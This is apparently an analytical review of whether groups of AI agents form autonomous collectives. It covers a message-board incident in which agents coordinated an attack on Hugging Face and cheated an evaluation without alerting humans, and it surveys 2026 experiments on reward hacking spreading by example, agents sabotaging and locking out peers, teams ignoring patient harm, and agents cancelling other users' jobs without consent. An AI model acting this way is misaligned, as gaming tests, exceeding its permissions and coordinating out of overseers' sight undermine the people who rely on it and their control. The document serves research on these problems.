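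These rough estimates suggest that one agent had a lot of influence without being in charge. Even when it was busiest, other agents made about four-fifths of the assignments, and it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

### HOLD, VETO and STOP

The agents labelled messages with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone temporarily, and VETO to block an action another agent had proposed.

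Sometimes this worked well. In one team, only the owner of a shared file was supposed to change it, but the file disappeared and the owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but wasn't sure whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It checked how long another agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Another agent asked the board whether to email an outside researcher and dropped the idea after a second agent vetoed it on ethical grounds.

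At other times the rules had little effect. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then went ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD.

Personal mailboxes show how a convention could spread. An agent created the first one on 9 July, but nobody used it. The next day a different agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main list had become too crowded. Another mailbox appeared about eight hours later. Within minutes an agent inspected it and copied the format, and the copy eventually collected 124 entries.

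This is much like stigmergy in termites, where traces of earlier work guide later work. No coordinator told the agents to use mailboxes. Much of the board's order was therefore self-organized, although some agents gave instructions.

### Agents that risked their own runs

Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of completing its task, while producing information that only other agents could use. Recruiters for these experiments often approached agents that had little of their budget left. One volunteer announced such an experiment and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents concluded that it would not return and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

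The agent KAM1196A was more hesitant. It first agreed to an experiment, writing in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." Later it tried to postpone it by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that KAM1196A had already lost its chance of a good score and that the results would help hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided to honour the commitment. METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

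"Sacrifice" may be too strong for much of this, because many of the volunteers were near the end of their runs or believed they had already failed. But agents also helped each other when they had more to lose, and METR found only a few explicit trades and no obvious free-riding. However, the agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it decided the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its task.

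### After the coordinators stopped

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because of something outside their control. All eleven agents that the investigation identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by then or soon afterwards. Activity fell sharply. We can't tell how much of the drop was due to losing the coordinators, because many ordinary members had also stopped and the attack had not produced the information the agents wanted.

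Some organization remained, and on 13 July another agent became an important coordinator. The same day, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. At least 19 agents sent a total of 429 signed messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and also began signing their messages. This is the best evidence that the board's practices could outlast the agents that started them.

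OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, and two days later agents were using new ones. The founder of the main new board did not know that another had started about five hours earlier. Agents like these seem inclined to create a board wherever they can, so a new board is not necessarily the old one repairing itself.

### How reliable is the evidence?

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. METR reports that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. Their analysis may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. The data cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI removed some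 details and allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, so much of the published reasoning is paraphrased.

I trust the broad counts and the messages that investigators traced to their senders more than the stories about what agents were trying to do. A model's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. KAM1196A wrote that it should obey the collective, but that thought may not have affected what it did next. We learn more from the fact that agents dropped a plan after a veto or copied a mailbox after seeing one, although we don't know what they would have done otherwise.

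### Did the board become something more than its members?

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, argues that the agents' use of the message board created a higher-level entity, which he calls the Board. The argument relies on self-transcendence, an idea taken from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. Individuals produce a social order through their interactions, and that order then constrains them as if it came from outside. Grinbaum gives four reasons for treating the Board as an entity:

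- It was **emergent**, because nobody set out to create it.
- It was **persistent**, because its projects and conventions survived changes in membership.
- It was **differentiated**, with coordinators, owners, recruiters and experimenters in a single collective.
- It was **normatively effective**, meaning that agents treated its demands as reasons to act, even when they hesitated or disobeyed.

The exchange with KAM1196A illustrates normative effectiveness, because another agent could appeal to a commitment and expect it to count. Some agents took their concerns to the board instead of to people. Only three to six agents in the transcripts considered alerting a human, and none did.

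Grinbaum concedes that the Board lacked a stable definition, a unified way of making decisions, and any way to hold the collective responsible. Its membership kept changing and its boundaries were porous. On this account, it was autonomous only in the sense that a queue or a market is, so the claim is plausible but modest. A queue constrains the people who form it, but it doesn't maintain itself as a cell does. Closure of constraints requires more than self-transcendence, because the constraints must also help maintain one another.

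The paper's title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. The agents swore no oath, but Grinbaum thinks people can make sense of a collective that formed gradually by retelling its history as if it had begun with one. The first request for help could take the place of the oath in that story, although the conventions that gave the board its influence developed only later. Such a story is also risky because blaming the Board can draw attention away from the people who designed and supervised the agents.

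*The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) offers a more cautious interpretation, comparing the agents to people who improvise ways of communicating after a disaster. Simon sees a social network with a range of responses, not a single actor, because some agents gave directions while others refused or challenged their peers. The hierarchy amounted to temporary delegation that other agents accepted. There is no evidence of stable rank, enforceable commands or control over resources, and it isn't clear that anyone enforced the conventions.

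Simon also points out that agents can coordinate well while holding false beliefs. Many agents shared a false belief about how OpenAI would judge their work, and they put great effort into a problem that didn't exist. Their agreement strengthened the belief without adding evidence for it.

These two accounts are mostly compatible, since a loose network can still produce rules that affect its members. They differ over whether to describe the network as one thing. I think Simon's description fits the record better, because the agents followed the conventions unevenly and had no way to make decisions as a group.

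### A causal test for collective agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a way to make this question depend less on how we choose to describe the group. Under its definition, a group is a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as one rational agent with a goal, and if those predictions still hold when somebody intervenes to change the group or its circumstances.

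Their simplest example is a machine-learning system with two parts. A critic predicts the reward that each action will bring, and an actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic aims only for accurate predictions and the actor only for high ones, but the pair behaves like a single agent that aims for the reward itself. If an engineer changes which action brings the most reward, the critic's predictions change and the actor switches to that action.

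To state the criterion formally, Jørgensen and colleagues compare a detailed model M, which represents every member, with a simpler model M*, which represents the group as one agent. A function τ translates outcomes in M into outcomes in M*, and a function ω does the same for interventions. Let V and V* be the variables in the two models. For every intervention y that ω can translate, the simpler model must give the same probabilities as the detailed one:

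P(τ(V) in M after y) = P(V* in M* after ω(y))

In other words, changing the members and then summarizing the outcome must give the same result as changing the single agent directly. The single agent must also respond rationally to its circumstances, usually by choosing whatever best serves its goal, and its response must vary with those circumstances. Without this last requirement, the test would be trivial, because anything can be described as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally well.

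Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be an agent in this demanding sense if no member changes its strategy when the rest of the system changes. The proof assumes that the simpler model preserves all the information on which the group's decision depends.

They tested the approach in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country used a voting rule to choose how much to pollute, and the researchers altered the citizens' preferences. They then tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent, and compared this with a baseline prediction that ignored the altered preferences.

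| Voting rule | Error treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments reward honest reporting of preferences | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The same population looked very much like five agents under two of the rules and nothing like them under the third. Collective agency can therefore depend on how members' choices are combined, not only on what the members are like.

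Nobody has applied this test to the message board. Researchers would first have to specify what the group decides, such as how many agents work on each project, and propose a goal for it, such as getting as many members as possible to pass. They would then intervene, perhaps by removing coordinators or making some tasks solvable, and check whether the agents redistributed their work as a single agent with that goal would. A model that treats the group as a single agent would also have to predict its behavior better than a model in which each agent pursues its own task and reads the same messages. A controlled version with 70 agents would be more practical to start with than the original incident.

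The existing record contains only hints about collective agency. On 11 July, hundreds of agents moved to the same project within hours of an early success. A collective acting as a single agent might shift its effort this way, but so might hundreds of separate agents with similar goals that saw the same news. Recruiters' preference for agents with little to lose is also consistent with a common goal. But agents sometimes overwrote each other's work, which suggests that any collective agency was patchy.

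Even a strong result would not establish second-order autonomy, because the causal test is about whether we can predict a group's behaviour from a goal, while autonomy is about what keeps the group in existence. The actor and critic, for example, pass the test although engineers built both and neither maintains the other.

### Applying the five conditions

The message board had some regulation but very little closure, whereas the bromeliad and its inhabitants may have closure without regulation.

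**Autonomous members.** The board did not meet this condition because its members, like most current AI agents, did not maintain themselves. That alone rules out second-order autonomy in the strict sense, but we can still use the other conditions to assess how much of the remaining structure the board had.

**Constraints that keep the group going.** The agents produced conventions, mailboxes, shared tools and a store of results that no single agent could have built up alone. Some supported each other. Signatures made it harder to fake a HOLD, for example, and a HOLD could protect a shared file. But OpenAI supplied the models, machines, storage and tasks, and the board neither made its members nor controlled who joined. Its membership grew when researchers launched more agents and shrank when runs ended. A honey bee colony raises new workers and a company hires them, but the board's recruiters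 could only approach agents that were already there.

The board was strongest at **regulating its members**. Assignments, vetoes and warnings changed what agents did in response to events, and the board's records guided newcomers after the agents that wrote them had gone. The pressure on KAM1196A resembled policing, but it consisted only of argument, and METR describes no penalty for ignoring a HOLD. Honey bee workers police each other much more effectively, by eating eggs that other workers lay.

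**Dynamic decoupling.** The written conventions were partly independent of the work they governed. Agents could impose or lift a HOLD without disrupting anyone's ability to operate, and the records outlasted many of the runs. The coordinators were much less independent. They were ordinary agents with their own tasks, used the same channel as everyone else, and often stopped at the same moment as the agents they directed. Japyassú and colleagues raised a similar objection about quick decisions in bee colonies, where bees use the same contacts to do the work and to coordinate it.

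**Regulation that maintains the group.** Some of the agents' rules helped keep the board usable. Mailboxes reduced crowding, and signatures protected trust. But most of the coordination served the agents' attempt to pass the evaluation. The risky experiments could even weaken the group, because they used up members it could not replace. When cells in an animal die for the good of the body, other cells can usually divide to replace them.

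## Experiments on cheating and checks in groups of AI agents

The message board's record shows what the agents did, but not what they would have done without a given rule or coordinator. Experiments can give better evidence about this, because researchers can run the same model alone and in a group, then change one feature at a time. Several experiments from 2026 tested ways to restrain agents that cheat or to regulate what a team does.

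Second-order autonomy requires a group to produce its own regulators, so it depends on who made a check as well as whether the check works. Only self-produced checks count, meaning those the group makes and would make again after losing them. A honey bee colony's policing is self-produced because the colony raises the workers that eat other workers' eggs. A check is installed if people outside the group create it and keep it running.

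### Agents with a test they can't honestly pass

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were told not to work around the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could either report the fault or submit correct code that failed the faulty test. An agent cheated if it broke the rule against workarounds to make that test pass.

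In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier code, usually with each entry labelled accepted or rejected. Vaid planted the same cheat in many of these records and varied one thing about how it appeared. Vaid fixed the design, the number of agents and the main comparisons before each experiment. A program flagged possible cheats, and language models that didn't know the experimental condition then read every flagged submission and a tenth of the others. The total of 20,111 agents counts each agent once for every round it worked, and about 80% of them ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

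When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In live teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, since teams were probably more likely to see a cheat on problems where cheating was easy. But planting a single accepted cheat in the record also had a large effect, raising the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% on gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% on the older gpt-4.1.

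The 44% starting point is high because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. That sentence alone produced many first cheats. Other single changes had very different effects on gpt-5.6-luna:

| Change | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence about acceptance, with no cheat to copy | 6% | 44% |
| A line saying an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance | 96% | 68% |
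| An honest agent's note in the record, above its own code | 96% | 93% |
| An honest agent's warning in the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the six commercial models. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat, which shows that putting agents in a team doesn't inevitably lead to copying. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

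### Why rejecting a cheat doesn't stop it

In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and both are probably right. Agents treat an accepted label as permission, which is why they copied accepted cheats much more often than rejected ones. They also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that every honest solution fails, and they can learn this even from a rejected cheat.

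When workers police a bee colony, they eat the egg, so it can't produce another cheat. The reviewer, however, left the rejected code where other agents could read it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

Warnings worked better, especially before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two.

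Vaid supplied the warnings, using messages that a model wrote from a fixed prompt, although they look like policing by other members. The results show that agents respond to policing, but not how often they would police each other unprompted.

### Spread by example

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

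On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. The comparison between neighbours is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid chose only where the first cheater went. Still, the experiments together leave little doubt that agents copy cheating they see.

In a tumour or the Cape honey bee, defection spreads by inheritance. Vaid's agents had no offspring and their weights stayed fixed, but the cheat still spread because agents read other agents' code.

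Cheating spreads faster by example than by inheritance, because one entry in a shared record can reach every agent at once. Cheating spread by example may also be easier to reverse. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing the agent removed most of the effect, whereas a mutated cell passes its mutation to its descendants.

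The distinction could no longer hold if developers trained a new model on records full of accepted cheats. The tendency might then pass into the weights, and so into every copy of the model. Vaid leaves open whether this would happen.

Cheating in these experiments is an imperfect stand-in for defection against a group. The agents broke a rule that Vaid had set, and their cheating didn't harm their teammates. It counts as defection if the team's purpose is to produce correct code, but Vaid set that purpose too. On the message board, many agents cheated to help other agents, so breaking an outside rule can be a way of helping the group.

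### Identical models with different goals

AI agents that run on the same model can still have conflicting goals, because an agent's goals come partly from its weights and partly from its instructions, and two copies of a model can have opposite instructions. This limits their resemblance to a perfect clone of bees, which would have no conflict over reproduction because the bees would share all their genes.

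Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. Although the agents were identical, they had no common interest in which language the program ended up in. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and lock each other out.

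The outcome depended on the model. In 98% of 120 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed on a truce, although some had first used force. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement.

Identical agents tend to behave alike, which can make a group more fragile. In one Anthropic experiment, agents played a repeated game in which each could cooperate or betray the others. They all adopted the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

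Giving agents a common goal in their instructions doesn't always make them cooperate either. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in which agents needed information from each other and could share it without losing anything. All the agents had instructions to maximize the group's revenue. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible result, while others stayed below 20%, partly because agents withheld information that would have helped their peers. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents with a common objective split into groups according to the model family the researchers told them they belonged to, so what an agent reads about itself can affect whom it cooperates with.

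### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also fail without any member defecting. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In one task, each agent or team had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient.

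No program could meet both the safety goal and the savings goal. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases means treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs $500 each, which brings the average to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as their standard.

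Teams running on the three most capable models caught far fewer cases than single agents did. The gap ranged from 35 to 59 percentage points and was largest for Claude Mythos Preview. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, that model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Evidently, how a model behaves alone or in one kind of team doesn't reliably predict how it will behave in another kind of team.

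The explanation that Srinivasan and colleagues propose is diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole. When agents did notice harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. To test this explanation, the researchers measured how much each arrangement improved on the basic team. They then recalculated the gain after accounting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it:

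| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain left after accounting for those behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the coders, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change anybody's work. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after accounting for testing and fixing, as expected if the lead works by making somebody take responsibility. The document seems instead to make each coder more cautious. Having coders review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to focus on safety. The chat's benefit could have been due to chance. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system didn't close the gap either,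 so it seems to matter that one particular agent has the job.

The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. The model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. On the news task, testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

A safety lead is a regulator in a fairly full sense, because it responds to problems by changing what other members have made. But the role came from the experimenters, who told the manager to appoint a lead and, in other runs, to write a safety document. The manager chose only which coder to appoint and what the document said.

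### One agent for each user

Agents in a shared workspace often act for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each user a separate agent and compared the result with a single coordinator that served everybody. The users had different requests but shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with agents able to message each other:

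| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for a software release | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

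Conflicting interests explain only part of this. In the computing budget task, many agents did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at least once in teams of four and 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different jobs to do. In the group orders, someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed to the order before the message arrived.

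Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because the agents freed resources for more valuable work. An action can therefore look like defection to one user and still help the group, so we have to decide whose interests define the group before we can classify the action.

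Paliskara and colleagues also tried several remedies. Teams of every size used their computing budget better when they had a lead with no jobs of its own. Such a lead is more independent of the work it regulates than the message board's coordinators, who had their own tasks. In the group orders, letting only a lead take the final step made almost no difference. Software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. When the researchers reran failed Claude Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

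Experimenters installed all of these remedies, and Paliskara and colleagues caution that a lead may not be available in systems that form on their own. In the clinic, Claude Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other and used only shared patient notes and the calendar did better than those that could message, 81% against 70%. This simpler form of coordination resembles stigmergy more than regulation, because each agent responded to traces that others had left.

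### Separate duties and restricted information

Many human institutions don't rely on their members being trustworthy. They separate duties, so that the person who prepares the accounts doesn't also audit them. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, applied this idea to a group of AI agents that writes documents:

1. A Composer writes a draft from source material.
2. A Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and returns it if any claim lacks support.
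3. A Critic, which can't open the sources, scores the draft from 0 to 100 for clarity and completeness.
4. The Composer revises the draft until its score reaches about 85.

The software gives the Critic no tool for retrieving sources, so the Critic, unlike a human reviewer, cannot break the restriction on what it reads.

Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator judged that 381 of 733 documents (52%) contained unsupported claims. Among 98 projects with complete scores, the average score rose by about 25 points between the first and last drafts. In one case, the Composer had to write a literature review from search results that didn't contain enough information. It first invented themes, which the Corroborator rejected. A plain list of the results then scored 28, and a refusal that offered four alternatives scored 85.

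These results are weaker than they look. A coin toss would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites takes as a sign of real quality control. The Critic's scores had to rise in successful projects because the system kept revising until they did. The study had no comparison group without the restrictions, and a person supervised the work throughout. Waites accepts that these are observations from a working system, not a controlled test, and that the Composer's access to writing about institutional design may have influenced the refusal.

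The system contains regulation, because the Corroborator's verdicts change what the Composer does next. The restriction on sources is a fixed constraint that makes one of the checks more independent. Waites designed both, and the agents didn't have to maintain either.

### When would a check belong to the group?

Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that prompts, permissions and similar arrangements sustain the organization of most AI collectives. A reviewer agent reviews because its role and the system's rules call for it. A check's origin doesn't settle whether it is the group's own, just as a bacterium built by chemists could still be autonomous. Bee colonies didn't invent policing either, since it evolved, but a colony raises new workers that police, and the instructions for making them are in its own members' genes. If an AI collective took over an installed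 safety lead, replaced it when it failed and adjusted its duties, the lead would gradually become the group's own.

The experiments' comparison groups give a rough idea of whether agents produce their own regulation unprompted. Teams without a lead had a chance to create one, at least where members could message each other. The agents that shared a computing budget didn't reliably find a substitute, and neither did the coders with a group chat. This is only weak evidence against self-produced regulation, because the runs were short and the agents already had assigned jobs. On the message board, agents did create conventions such as HOLD and VETO.

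Other experiments let agents shape their own checks. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which agents could join an institution that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Models trained for extended reasoning chose the one without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents chose the one with punishment and cooperated. The agents could choose whether to be policed, but the experimenters had built both institutions.

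In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a simulated fishery, and each needed seven units of fish per round. They could write laws as short programs and vote on them, including laws to limit catches, impose penalties or exile members. When the fishery could supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 the agents needed, 75% of communities with self-government lasted twelve rounds without starvation, compared with 52.5% of those without it. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

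When the lake's supply fell to 28 units, enough for only four agents, self-government made almost no difference. The agents often proposed laws that would have removed members, but voted them down. In a separate test, how the ballot presented a law strongly affected whether it passed. Removals passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody.

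The fishery's laws are closer to self-produced regulation than anything in the other experiments, because the agents wrote the laws that then limited what they could do. But Rehm's software counted the votes, checked the laws and enforced them every round. If that software had stopped, the agents couldn't have replaced it. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that building social norms into agents shows that they can follow them, but gives little evidence of whether norms would arise without help. According to *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), experimenters have often supplied the payoffs as well, so the results don't show what agents would treat as important on their own.

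Outside the laboratory, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found signs of policing on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Posts with risky instructions were more likely than other posts to attract replies that enforced a norm. The study didn't track whether those replies changed what any agent did. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the agents were given a file of instructions to check the site every 30 minutes, which also urged them to take part, so their participation was partly a result of those instructions.

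The clearest check that the agents produced themselves came from the dispute over programming languages. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents proposed and ran a performance contest between their versions, and the losers gave up their assigned goals. Anthropic found that the agent favouring Rust had looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably suit Rust. Still, nobody outside the group had designed the contest or enforced its result. The contest settled one dispute, but the agents didn't turn it into a standing way of regulating each other.
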